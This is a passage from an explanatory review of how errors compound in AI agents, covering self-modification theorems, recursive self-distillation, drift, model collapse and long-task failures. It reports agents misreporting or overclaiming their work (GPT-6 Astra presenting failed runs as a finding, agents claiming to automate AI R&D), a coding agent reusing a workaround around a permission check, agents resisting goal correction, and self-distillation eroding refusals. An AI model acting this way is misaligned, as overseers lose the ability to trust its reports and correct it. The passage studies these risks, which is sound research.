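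Having an undo command doesn't guarantee that an agent can recover from a mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into those the agent can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible. To restore an earlier state safely, an agent needs a record of that state, permission to restore it, and a tested way of doing so. It must also avoid destroying later work. If a colleague has added 500 orders to a table since the agent changed it, restoring a backup from before the change removes those orders too.

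For irreversible actions, the agent has to catch the error before it acts. The learner in an earlier section that errs once per 1,000 steps and cannot recover loses 368 points out of 1,000. If a check before each action stops nine in ten of these errors, the loss falls to about 48 points. A check after the action doesn't reduce the loss, however accurate it is.

Such checks can also keep an agent from finishing its tasks. Zhuang and colleagues tested a reviewer that blocked any action it judged unsafe. GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer tasks with the reviewer, but the reviewer made little difference for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

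## What happens when an agent can change itself?

An agent that can edit files can often edit some of its own instructions, notes or tools, and a mistake there may affect everything it does afterwards. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, scores well on the task and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on that work may learn the workaround too.

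### Choosing the next policy

A reassuring theoretical result about such agents comes from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). In the paper's model, with each action the agent both affects the world and picks the policy that will choose its next action. The agent stays the same if it picks its current policy again. In the database migration, an agent might use a single action to copy a table and switch to a policy that no longer counts the rows afterwards.

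In this model, a policy is a rule that takes the whole history and returns an action. A learning algorithm that changes its behaviour with experience therefore counts as one fixed policy, and the agent modifies itself only when it replaces that rule.

Whether self-modification does harm depends on how the agent evaluates its options. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it change its own goal to one that gives every situation the maximum score. An agent that scores each future by the goals it will have by then will use the bug. A second kind of agent scores the future by its present goals but predicts it as if it would keep its present policy. This agent is indifferent to modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. A third kind also uses its present goals but predicts what the new policy would do. It doesn't use the bug, because its modified self would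 stop trying to win.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of the third kind loses nothing by changing itself if it optimizes perfectly. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so a successor that would act worse than the original policy after even one observation has a lower expected value, and a perfect optimizer won't choose it. The successor it does choose is therefore just as good in every situation that can follow. The same argument applies to each successor's own choice for as long as the agent runs.

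The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. It also shows only that the agent keeps acting well by its original goals and beliefs, including any errors in them. If the designers gave the agent a slightly wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to change that goal. Exploring also usually lowers the reward an agent expects, so the agent may modify itself to stop exploring and never discover that its world model is wrong.

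### A guarantee that weakens with time

Tětek and colleagues use the same model but allow the agent to be slightly imperfect. An *ε-optimizer* is an agent whose expected discounted value is within ε of the best attainable. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 point per step, an agent can earn at most 100 discounted points, so with ε = 0.01 it loses at most a ten-thousandth of that maximum.

They prove that after t steps, the expected loss from then on can be as large as

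ε / γ^t

up to the maximum of 1/(1−γ). The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the policy in charge after t steps will lose δ points, counted from that moment. Seen from the start, discounting shrinks this loss to γ^t · δ. The agent promised at the start to lose no more than ε, so γ^t · δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γ^t.

For γ = 0.99, the permitted loss starts at 0.01 points, doubles about every 69 steps, and reaches the full 100 after about 917 steps.

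A simple example comes close to this limit. The agent has two actions, one that earns a point and one that earns nothing. Each policy from 1 to 917 earns a point and then switches the agent to the next policy. Every policy after 917 earns nothing. At the start, the lost points are worth only 0.0099, so the agent keeps its promise. Measured from step 918, however, the agent loses every point it could still have earned.

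Making the agent more accurate delays this only a little, since with ε ten times smaller the permitted loss takes about 229 more steps to reach 100. The delay is much longer if the agent is more patient. With γ = 0.999 and a starting loss that is again a ten-thousandth of the maximum, the permitted loss takes about 9,200 steps to reach the maximum.

The limit applies to the average over possible runs, so a single run can go wrong much earlier. For example, an agent could immediately switch to a policy that earns nothing after an observation that has a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring. The agent would lose only about 0.01 points on average, but nearly 100 in a run where the observation occurs.

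The agent has done almost nothing wrong by its own standards, since it barely values the points it lost. The loss matters to designers who care about the distant future and used discounting only because planning without it was too hard.

### The same number in four places

Tětek and colleagues then study agents that optimize perfectly but have the wrong goal, world model or discount factor. The table gives their upper bounds on each agent's loss from the stated moment onwards, with γ = 0.99, a maximum of 100 points and every error set to 0.01.

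| Error of 0.01 in | At the start | After 460 steps | After 690 steps | After 917 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | 0.01 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| Goal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Discount factor | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| World model | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Only the error in the first row grows. A perfect optimizer with a wrong goal never picks a successor that scores worse on that goal, so the limit of 2 per cent given earlier still holds. In the worst case, it rates two actions as equally good when one is really better by 0.02 points per step, and it always takes the worse one. It then loses 2 points over an effective horizon of 100 steps.

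The third row describes an agent that uses a discount factor of 0.98 when the right one is 0.99. Suppose it can have either 1 point per step for 35 steps and then nothing, or nothing for 35 steps and then 1 point per step forever. It slightly prefers the first, although the second is worth about 41 points more under the correct discount factor.

The world-model error is the most damaging, even though it never grows. Its limit of 99.5 is the doubled simulation-lemma bound given earlier. In the paper's example, the agent loses about 66 points. One action is safe, while the other has a 2 per cent chance at each step of ending all future reward. The agent believes that each has a 1 per cent chance. Both beliefs are off by only one percentage point, but they make the actions look equally good, so the agent may take the dangerous one every time and survive for about 50 steps on average instead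 of forever.

Random errors do less harm, but the harm isn't always small. When each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, the agent in the paper's examples loses about 0.5 points from goal errors and at least 11 from world-model errors.

The error from imperfect choices compounds, but it is harmless for hundreds of steps. The permitted loss passes 2 points after about 527 steps and 66 points only after about 876. By contrast, an error that stays bounded can remove two thirds of the value as early as the first step.

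### Whether self-modification causes the growth

These figures are hard to compare because the four errors have different units. For choosing actions, the 0.01 is measured in points over the agent's whole future. For the goal it is in points per step, for the world model it is a probability, and for the discount factor it is a difference between two factors. An agent with a goal error of 0.01 may fall 2 points short of the best, which is 200 times what the imperfect optimizer in the first row may lose at the start. If the imperfect optimizer could also lose 2 points at the start, the limit on its loss would reach 100 points after about 389 steps.

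The growth in the first row comes from discounting. A promise made at the start barely constrains step 918, because discounting gives that step about a ten-thousandth of its full weight. An agent can exploit this without modifying itself. A fixed policy that earns a point at each of the first 917 steps and nothing afterwards loses exactly as much as the chain of 917 policies. It never has to replace itself, because it can count the steps from its history.

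Tětek and colleagues claim that self-modification makes a difference, and they assert in their proof that for agents without this ability "the optimization guarantee stays the same". The fixed policy above is a counterexample if the guarantee applies only at the start, which is all their theorem assumes. Their assertion is correct if the guarantee is stronger and requires the policy to be within ε of the best in every situation the agent might meet.

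Self-modification does matter under that stronger guarantee. Policy 1 in the chain would pass a test in every situation, because it begins a sequence of 917 good steps wherever it starts. But it acts only once before an untested policy replaces it. A fixed policy that passed the same test would stay within ε of the best at every step. The table shows how the loss depends on what the designers have established.

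| What is within ε of the best | Fixed policy | Agent that can modify itself |
|---|---|---|
| The first policy, judged at the start | Loss can grow | Loss can grow |
| The first policy, judged in every situation | Loss stays within ε | Loss can grow |
| Whichever policy is in charge, judged at every step | Loss stays within ε | Loss stays within ε |

Testing an agent thoroughly before release is less useful if the agent can replace the policy that its designers tested. Testing each replacement before the agent adopts it would restore the guarantee that the original test provided.

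The limits in the other three rows also depend on strong assumptions. All three hold only for perfect optimizers. If the agent is also slightly imperfect in choosing actions, the limits add up, including the one that grows. The theorems on goals and beliefs also require the error to stay below 0.01 after every possible history. An agent whose inventory of a database becomes less accurate each day doesn't meet this condition, and neither does one with a reward model that is badly wrong in rare cases.

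### Models that train on their own answers

Language models already help produce their successors when designers train them on their own output. In *self-distillation*, one copy of a model acts as the teacher and gets a prompt with extra text, such as feedback. Another copy, the student, learns to give the teacher's answers from the prompt alone. The procedure is *recursive* if the designers repeat it with the latest student as the next teacher.

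*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) tested what this does to a model's refusals. It used 20 harmful requests that the models initially answered safely or refused. The extra text was always the same harmless phrase, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The paper then measured how often the model complied with 440 other harmful requests.

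When the extra text was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the answers, compliance rose from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 14B and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 14B. Qwen3 took 120 updates, or six passes through the 20 requests, and Phi-4 took 80, or four passes. When the student wrote the answers and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each token, compliance still reached about 50 per cent. Compliance did not rise with a control phrase that told the model not to help.

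An ablation suggests that recursion caused the rise, because compliance did not increase when Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the original model as the teacher throughout. If the extra text shifts a model's answers by one unit, a student of a fixed teacher moves one unit and stops. But if each student becomes the next teacher, the target moves too, and after 100 rounds the model may be 100 units from where it began, even though no round added a larger error than the first.

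This can't be the whole explanation, because adding the phrases to a prompt did not make the original models more compliant. The researchers found that the model changed most in the first few tokens of its answers, where refusals usually begin. They hypothesize that the phrase slightly shifts these tokens and that repeated training amplifies the shift.

The effect also appeared in other versions of the experiment. Compliance with harmful requests rose to as much as 55 per cent when another model played a friendly user who praised the refusals, and to as much as 64 per cent when that user only stated a harmless preference about presentation before each answer. Randomly generated harmless requests did not cause the effect by themselves, but harmless requests the researchers selected to cause it did. Larger models changed more, and Qwen3 32B's compliance rose by 64 percentage points. Scores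 on school mathematics and following instructions did not fall, so ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the change.

The reported figures come from the point in training at which the models scored worst for safety, excluding models that had begun to produce nonsense. They therefore show how far the drift can go, not how far it has gone at a typical stopping point. The researchers' procedure, not the models, picked each successor, so the theorem about agents that judge modifications by their present goals doesn't apply.

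### Drift without retraining

A model can also revise its answers repeatedly without any change to its parameters. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. The model received feedback on its last answer and tried again, for up to 20 cycles. A drift index compared each new answer with the first one in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical pattern.

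The index rose early and levelled off after three to five cycles. It averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three subjects, below the alarm threshold of 0.44. The quality score rose by 18 per cent in programming but only 4 per cent in truthfulness, where the model broke the rules 170 times, mostly by making things up.

The experiment can't establish that this error is bounded, although it looks that way. A run stopped when the index crossed its threshold, which itself helps keep the average low. Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the model without these safeguards for comparison. The index also counts any change from the first answer as drift, even a correction. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within 20 cycles, 27.5 per cent and 91.5 per cent.

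### Replacing old data or adding to it

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept training their models for long enough, the models produced nonsense or repeated one string over and over, a kind of breakdown researchers call *model collapse*. How errors build up before this happens depends partly on what happens to the original data.

Suppose a model must learn the average length of a copying job. It starts with 100 real measurements that typically differ from the true average by ten minutes, so its estimate is typically off by one minute. It then generates 100 artificial measurements around its estimate, with the same spread, and the designers train the next model on those.

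If the artificial data replace the old data, each round adds a new random error of about one minute to the previous round's estimate. The total error grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as described earlier, so after 100 rounds the estimate is typically off by ten minutes.

If the designers instead add the new data to everything they already have, the new measurements make up only half of the data in round 2, a third in round 3 and a hundredth in round 100. Their random error counts for correspondingly less. The average squared error after n rounds is

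1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, so the estimate is typically off by less than 1.3 minutes no matter how many rounds follow, even though the real measurements make up only 1 per cent of the data after 100 rounds.

Adding data works less well against errors that always point the same way. Suppose every artificial dataset is also 0.1 minutes too high. After 100 rounds, this bias alone adds up to 9.9 minutes with replacement, but only about 0.4 minutes with accumulation. With accumulation, it reaches about 0.9 minutes after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing without limit, though extremely slowly. The harmless phrase in the self-distillation experiment probably acts more like such a bias than like random noise, since it was the same in every round.

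Model collapse is also different from a loss of safety. Gong and colleagues point out that a model whose output has lost its variety hasn't necessarily broken any safety rule. Conversely, the self-distilled models became unsafe while they still wrote fluently and solved mathematics problems.

### Edits that make learning harder

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) argues that the edits an agent makes to itself can also leave it unable to learn from new evidence, even if each edit looked useful.

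The paper's example is an agent that sorts numbers into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. It can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different numbers. If the labels were chosen by coin toss, the agent will score perfectly on those 20 numbers but get only about half of new ones right. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the existing data, so a score based on those data gives the agent no reason to stop.

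The usual measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree 19, it is 20. Wang and colleagues consider all the predictors that an agent could reach by editing itself. They prove that a learner can guarantee good results on this collection, whatever the source of the data, only if the collection's VC dimension is finite.

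The proof applies a classical theorem about learning to the set of predictors an agent can reach. A separate result shows that some agents do exceed the limit, but it assumes that the agent's utility includes a bonus for flexibility and that a more flexible version is always available. An agent whose utility depends only on how well it does its task might stop before reaching it.

Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do well on new data even though they are flexible enough to fit random labels. The theorem rules out a single guarantee that covers every version the agent may become. At any given moment, though, the agent in their example has made only finitely many edits, so its current polynomial has a finite degree.

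Checking each edit on fresh data helps, but it isn't enough if the agent can try many edits, because the best score may be mostly luck. If 1,000 useless predictors each guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no test questions, the best of them will get about 66 right. Wang and colleagues therefore propose two conditions for accepting an edit. The predictor it produces must belong to a family of limited flexibility that the designers fixed in advance, and its error on the test data must fall by a large enough margin.

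Suppose the test misjudges the error of any predictor in the family by at most 2 percentage points. It could make the old predictor look 2 points worse than it is and the new one 2 points better, exaggerating the improvement by 4 points. If the margin for accepting an edit is a 5-point fall in measured error, each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least 1 point. An agent that starts with an error of 30 per cent, in a family whose best predictor has an error of 10 per cent, can therefore make at most 20 such edits.

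This method needs a lot of data. For a family with a VC dimension of 100, the possible misjudgment is on the order of 10 percentage points with 10,000 test examples and 1 point with a million. The examples must come from the same source as the agent's future work. The agent must also be unable to edit the conditions, because it could then score better by relaxing them. Wang and colleagues say they haven't fully solved this problem.

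Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) also warn, in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, that an agent may keep performing well while becoming harder for humans to correct. For example, an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might come to give the corrections less weight. If each edit reduced that weight by 1 per cent, 37 per cent would remain after 100 edits and less than 1 per cent after 500. Tests of the agent's current behaviour might show nothing unusual until somebody tried to correct the agent.

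Their evidence for this is slight. In a small simulation, they trained one classifier for a limited time and another for more than twice as long, then gave both the same correction. Before the correction, the classifiers' accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The improvement from the correction was 0.0050 for the first and 0.0044 for the second, but the reported spread around each figure was more than 0.003.

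## Which errors stop agents in long autonomous work?

The theorems on policies, world models and value estimates assume that these are separate parts of an agent, so a theorist can add error to one without changing the others. A language-model agent has a single network that writes text. In one paragraph it may describe the state of a database, predict what a command will do, choose the command and declare the job nearly finished. When such an agent fails after hours of work, researchers often can't tell from the text which of these went wrong.

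Chen and colleagues describe three common failures on long tasks. Agents forget earlier decisions, announce that half-finished jobs are done, and slowly drift away from their goals. The same kind of failure can come from different errors. For example, an agent might announce that a half-finished migration is done because of a world-model error (it wrongly believes the last tests passed), a value-estimate error (it thinks the remaining work hardly matters), or a goal error (it was only ever trying to get the job marked as complete).

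### One failure, four labels

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text each model could produce (the token budget), so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

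This was a policy error, because a careful researcher would have tried a few runs first and raised the budget. It was also a world-model error, since GPT-6 Astra seems to have expected the budget to be enough and then misjudged why the answers were missing. If it suspected a fault but thought the report was good enough to hand in, it made a value-estimate error. If it was trying to produce something that looked like a finding, its goal was wrong.

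Each label suggests a different remedy. Recording in the log when a run has hit its limit might fix the world-model error, but it would not help with an agent that optimizes only for how its report looks.

Researchers could also disagree about when the experiment failed. Suppose the tested models answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly in the runs that finished. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives a score of 55 per cent. If the missing answers were to harder questions, and the models would have got 40 per cent of them right with a larger budget, the true score is 63 per cent. Leaving out the missing answers gives 70 per cent, which is also wrong, so the only good fix is to rerun those questions.

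GPT-6 Astra's first error was in the budget. Before it interpreted the results, that mistake would have lost about a fifth of the runs. Afterwards, anyone who relied on its conclusion would have inherited the mistake. An analyst could therefore trace the failure to the budget, as the first error, or to the interpretation, as the last chance to save the experiment.

### Supplying one part from outside

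In a cleaner test, researchers supply one part of the agent's work themselves, leave the rest of the agent unchanged and measure what improves. Sinha and colleagues did this in their running-sum task by supplying the plan and the knowledge, so that only execution errors remained. In the database migration, researchers could give the agent a correct inventory before every command. If it then finished many more migrations, errors about the migration's state must have been stopping it.

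This shows how much a repair helps, but not what share of the failures each error causes. Suppose an agent loses track of the database in half of its runs and, independently, chooses a bad command in half, and either mistake ruins the run. It succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Giving it a correct inventory raises this to 50 per cent, as does correcting its commands, and doing both raises it to 100 per cent. The inventory therefore adds 25 percentage points for the original agent and 50 for one that already chooses good commands.

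The shares of failures attributed to each error can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose runs fail only when the agent mistakes the live server for the test server and has also forgotten to make a backup. Eliminating either mistake would prevent every failure, so each seems to account for all of them.

Results for different *harnesses* show such an interaction in real agents. A harness is the software that runs a model's commands, stores its notes and controls what it sees. Ma and colleagues reproduce the official results of two models in four harnesses on WeaveBench, the benchmark of mixed screen and command-line work. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

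| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Codex CLI | 13.2% | 35.1% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each did best in their own company's harness, Claude Code and Codex CLI respectively. Claude Opus 4.7 was 26 points ahead in Claude Code and 22 points behind in Codex CLI. These figures can't establish how many of the failures the model caused, because that depends on the harness. Chen and colleagues consider this one of the field's most important open measurement problems.

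### False predictions that did little harm

Suppose an agent tries to open a door, assumes it has opened, and plans a route through it. If the door is still shut and the agent doesn't check, its next several decisions may rest on a false belief. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) calls such a belief a *hallucinated state* and tests what happens when a separate world model helps the agent avoid it.

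Hybrid World-Model Planning uses a small network, trained on real transitions, to predict what each available action would do. The language model receives the actions that the network rates most valuable and those it rates riskiest, then chooses an action and predicts the outcome. If its prediction differs too much from the network's, the language model has to reconsider.

Success rose from 66.8 to 83.8 per cent in four kinds of planning task, including workflows and repairs after cascading failures, and from 47.1 to 75.8 per cent on long tasks. The share of false claims about the next state fell from 20.5 to 7.9 per cent.

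Song and Cai also supplied the network's predictions one kind at a time, which comes close to comparing the components directly.

| Prediction supplied | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| How risky the action is | 65.7% |
| Whether the action is allowed | 66.0% |
| Which items it affects | 67.6% |
| How valuable it is | 67.8% |
| How it changes the state | 70.3% |

Predicting state changes added 5.4 points, and estimating value added 2.9. By this measure, the agent's world-model errors hurt its performance more than its value errors did, though a better value estimator might have helped more.

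These figures come from a program that imitates a language model, including how often it makes false claims and what happens after a correction. Song and Cai calibrated the program on real runs of GPT-4o mini. If the calibration overstates the harm a false claim does, the results will too. The same caution applies to their finding that an ordinary agent's error rate rose from 24 per cent at the first step to 39 per cent at the tenth.

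In live runs of GPT-4o mini on the four kinds of task, the world model again cut the share of false claims, from 17.6 to 3.5 per cent, but the agent succeeded every time with or without it. These totals cover only completed runs. In another set of live results, for the workflow tasks alone, success rose from 75.5 to 79.5 per cent with the world model. In a third live test, where the agent had to follow links through a database of facts, 88.8 per cent of its claims about the state were false without the world model, but it still succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time.

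The likely reason is that the agent received the true state again before each action, so its false predictions lasted only one step. A false prediction could still lead to a bad choice on that step.

Song and Cai found that more accurate world models didn't help more. They tried six networks that predicted the next state with 69.8 to 99.5 per cent accuracy. The combined system succeeded 76.5 to 78.2 per cent of the time, and the least accurate network gave the second-best result. All six networks predicted changes in the state with at least 98.5 per cent accuracy, and that may be the only accuracy that matters. But some of the combined system's gain may come simply from making the agent reconsider.

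### Losing track of a growing state

An agent that has to keep its own record of the state is at greater risk, because a wrong entry stays until something corrects it. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) built such an agent, which calls a language model three times per step. The first call reads the record and chooses an action, another updates the record from what the agent observes, and the third looks for errors but can't block the action. A simulator tracks the true state, so Song and Cai could compare the record with it at every step.

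In the main test, the agent had 40 steps to move objects between rooms and containers. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every puzzle with five things to keep track of and none with 20 or more. In a finer scan, the drop came at about 14.

Independent errors at a constant rate can't explain such a sharp drop. If each item in the puzzle had the same small chance of going wrong at each step, the success rate with 20 items would be the success rate with five, raised to the fourth power. Even if the true rate with five were only 97 per cent, the rate with 20 would still be about 89 per cent. So either the agent makes more mistakes per item as the record grows, or mistakes cause further mistakes.

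Song and Cai expect accumulating errors to produce a gradual decline, so they take the sharp drop as evidence of something else, such as a limit on how much state the agent can maintain. But compounding can also produce a sharp drop. In the recursion e(t+1) = L · e(t) + ε, suppose tracking a few more items raises L from 0.95 to 1.05. Over 40 steps, an early error shrinks to 13 per cent of its size when L is 0.95 and grows sevenfold when L is 1.05. The success rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The step limit may also have contributed to the drop, because it was 40 for all puzzles and larger ones may need more moves.

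The researchers then asked what went wrong first. They marked when the record's recent agreement with the true state fell below one half, and when the agent first tried something impossible, such as using a container that wasn't available. They did this for two models in the puzzle and in two other simulated settings, navigation and chains of software tools. In failed runs near the drop where both events occurred, the record failed first 71 to 78 per cent of the time. Both events happened on the same step in 22 to 26 per cent of these runs, and the impossible action came first in at most 3 per cent. The typical lead was two steps.

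This is good evidence that a wrong picture of the world usually comes before an impossible action. It is weaker evidence that world-model errors matter more than policy errors, because the test doesn't count most policy errors. For example, carrying the wrong box into the wrong room is a bad choice but not an impossible action. An agent with an accurate record would also seldom try to use a container that it knows is unavailable. This biased the comparison toward blaming the record, although the researchers counted the record as failing only when it was badly wrong.

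The researchers chose the puzzle for their main experiments because it was the only one of the three environments to pass a pilot test, which required steadily falling success and drops of at least 20 points. Success also fell to zero in the other two environments, but with boundaries of different shapes.

Song and Cai's estimates don't clearly support their claim that stronger models reach the boundary later. GPT-4o mini reached it at about 19 items, the larger GPT-4o at about 16, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14 and Llama 3 70B at 10. The order may reflect how well each model handled the required format for the record.

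### Writing out each step

Commercial models learn from data that outsiders can't inspect, so it's hard to know whether a model fails at a long task because it lacks a fact, a skill or practice. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on invented crafting tasks. The model had to make a target item, such as a potion, by combining materials according to recipes it had learned in training. Its inventory also held some materials as distractions.

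One version of the model named each action directly. The other first wrote out what it needed, which recipe produced it, which inventory items fitted the recipe and what would result. The table shows the gain in success from writing this out. The last column shows the expected gain if each version made errors at the constant rate implied by its results on short tasks.

| Steps required | Measured gain | Expected gain |
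|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 9.4 points | 9.4 points |
| 6 to 8 | 39.3 points | about 20 points |
| 9 to 20 | 45.8 points | about 36 points |

A small difference per step becomes a large one over many steps, which explains much of the growth in the benefit without any compounding of errors. But the measured gains are larger than this effect alone would produce, especially on medium-length tasks. Either the model that acted directly got worse per step as tasks got longer, or the steps of longer tasks were harder.

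Planning and extra computation could explain part of the gain, along with a better world model. The written text included a plan, in which the model worked backwards from the target through all the items it would need, and writing gave the model more computation before each action. A version that wrote out only the present state would separate these effects.

Another experiment shows that accuracy on short tasks can be a poor predictor of success on longer ones. A model trained only on tasks of up to five steps completed 90 per cent of them. At the same rate of error per step, it would have completed about 78 per cent of tasks with six to eight steps, but it completed only 0.4 per cent of those and none of the longer ones. Its training had included the individual recipes, but not such long sequences of them.

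The model failed on the longer tasks because they put it in situations its training had never covered, as the edge of the road did for the early steering networks, and not because a small error grew over time. When Men and colleagues included 5 per cent of the available middle-length examples in training, the share of middle-length tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 0.8 to 52 per cent. Including the same percentage of long examples raised the share of long tasks solved from zero to 11 per cent.

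Men and colleagues trained one model on four styles of good decision and another on the same four plus eight styles of poor ones. The second model could still do some short tasks but almost none of the longer ones, and letting it try several times didn't help. The researchers attribute this to compounding errors. That may be right, but independent errors could produce the same pattern. If every step had to be right, an agent that chose well on 70 per cent of steps would complete 34 per cent of three-step tasks and less than 1 per cent of 15-step tasks. The agents could also take at most 20 steps, so on the longest tasks a detour could make them run out of steps even if it did no other harm.

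Trainers face the attribution problem too. When a run of several hundred steps fails, the final result alone doesn't show which steps to change. Men and colleagues compared a method that scores whole attempts with one in which a teacher model assesses every token the student model writes. Token-level assessment worked in a wider range of conditions, particularly when tasks were long and the original training data were poor. But when the teacher used recipes the student had never learned, the training could damage the student's existing knowledge without fully replacing it.

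### Overrating finished work

Value errors can do far more harm in most professional work than in crafting tasks and puzzles, because the agent has to judge for itself whether a draft is good enough. Those simulated tasks have a definite end, and the simulator detects when the agent has reached it.

In Epoch AI's October study, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the standards that the organisation applies to its staff's work. But according to Hong and colleagues, a manager would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. The 65 per cent average leaves out a simple chart-making task, which Epoch had removed because Fable 5.1 could usually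 do it in one try.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, and found that none met the employee standard either.

One possible reason is that an agent hands in its first attempt. This is a policy error if the agent never thinks of trying again, and a value error if it overrates the first attempt. Researchers could test for the value error by asking an agent to compare its own draft with a better one by a human, because this doesn't require the agent to act or predict anything. An agent that chose its own draft might do so because it likes that kind of work, not because the work is its own. For example, a model that likes crowded charts will produce them and will also like them when someone else does. Asking each model to judge the others' work as well as its own would help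 to separate these explanations.

By itself, an agent's tendency to overrate its own work does bounded harm. If it overrates its drafts by five marks out of 100, it rejects a better alternative only when the alternative is less than five marks better, so it loses at most five marks per choice. The greater danger is that it stops looking for mistakes. In the earlier example where two later steps use each result, an agent that succeeded 80 per cent of the time at each stage of correction produced 0.98 new wrong results from every old one. If overconfidence, a value error, cuts its detection rate to 60 per cent and changes nothing else, that figure rises to 1.23, and world-model errors that were bounded start to compound.

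A long research project gives an agent many chances to stop too early. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents had to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with a technique that humans had recently invented and the agents had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. According to the article's subtitle, AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim otherwise.

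Overclaiming may reflect a value error, but it doesn't explain the low score. An agent may settle for a weak idea because it overrates it or because it has nothing better to try. Giving the agent an accurate outside score after every experiment would help only in the first case. The early results also cover only one human technique, and agents may find other discoveries easier to match.

### Why the shares don't compare

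The studies seem to disagree about which errors matter most, but they measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Cai, growing state | What failed first in failed runs | The record in 71–78%, an impossible action in 0–3% |
| Song and Cai, supplied predictions | Success with and without a world model | Up 17 points in simulation, unchanged at 100% in the main live test |
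| Men and colleagues | Success with and without written reasoning | Up 45.8 points on long tasks |
| Hong and colleagues | Share of an employer's standards met | 65% for the best models |

The 71 to 78 per cent in the first row is a share of failed runs and describes the order of events, whereas the 45.8 points in the third row are the effect of a treatment, measured across all attempts. Neither figure shows what proportion of long tasks fail because of world-model errors. The fourth row gives examples of poor judgement but doesn't assign causes or count how often each example occurred.

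The tasks also limit which errors a study can find. Studies of simulated puzzles will tend to find world-model errors, because a complete record of the true state makes false beliefs easy to count. The puzzles also have a known goal and an automatic check for success, so an agent has little opportunity to overrate its work. Studies of professional work will tend to find errors of judgement. At Epoch, evaluators could see that a chart was cluttered or a conclusion unsound, but nobody could compare the model's beliefs with a true state at every step.

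The studies also cover different generations of models. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are much weaker than the models Epoch tested, and Men and colleagues used a small model limited to crafting. Leading models may have largely overcome the problem of tracking 20 objects and now fail mainly at judging their work. Or they may still have the same tracking problem with something much larger, such as a company's whole software system. METR's rising time horizons fit both possibilities, because they are based only on whether each attempt succeeded.

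None of these studies gives agents each kind of help in turn on the same long tasks. Researchers could do this by copying an unfinished run several times, as Zhuang and colleagues did when they tested rewinding. One copy would receive a correct account of the state, another an expert's next few commands, and a third an outside assessment of the work so far. Researchers could give more copies two kinds of help at once to test whether the errors interact. They would also need to leave one copy without help, since some runs recover on their own.
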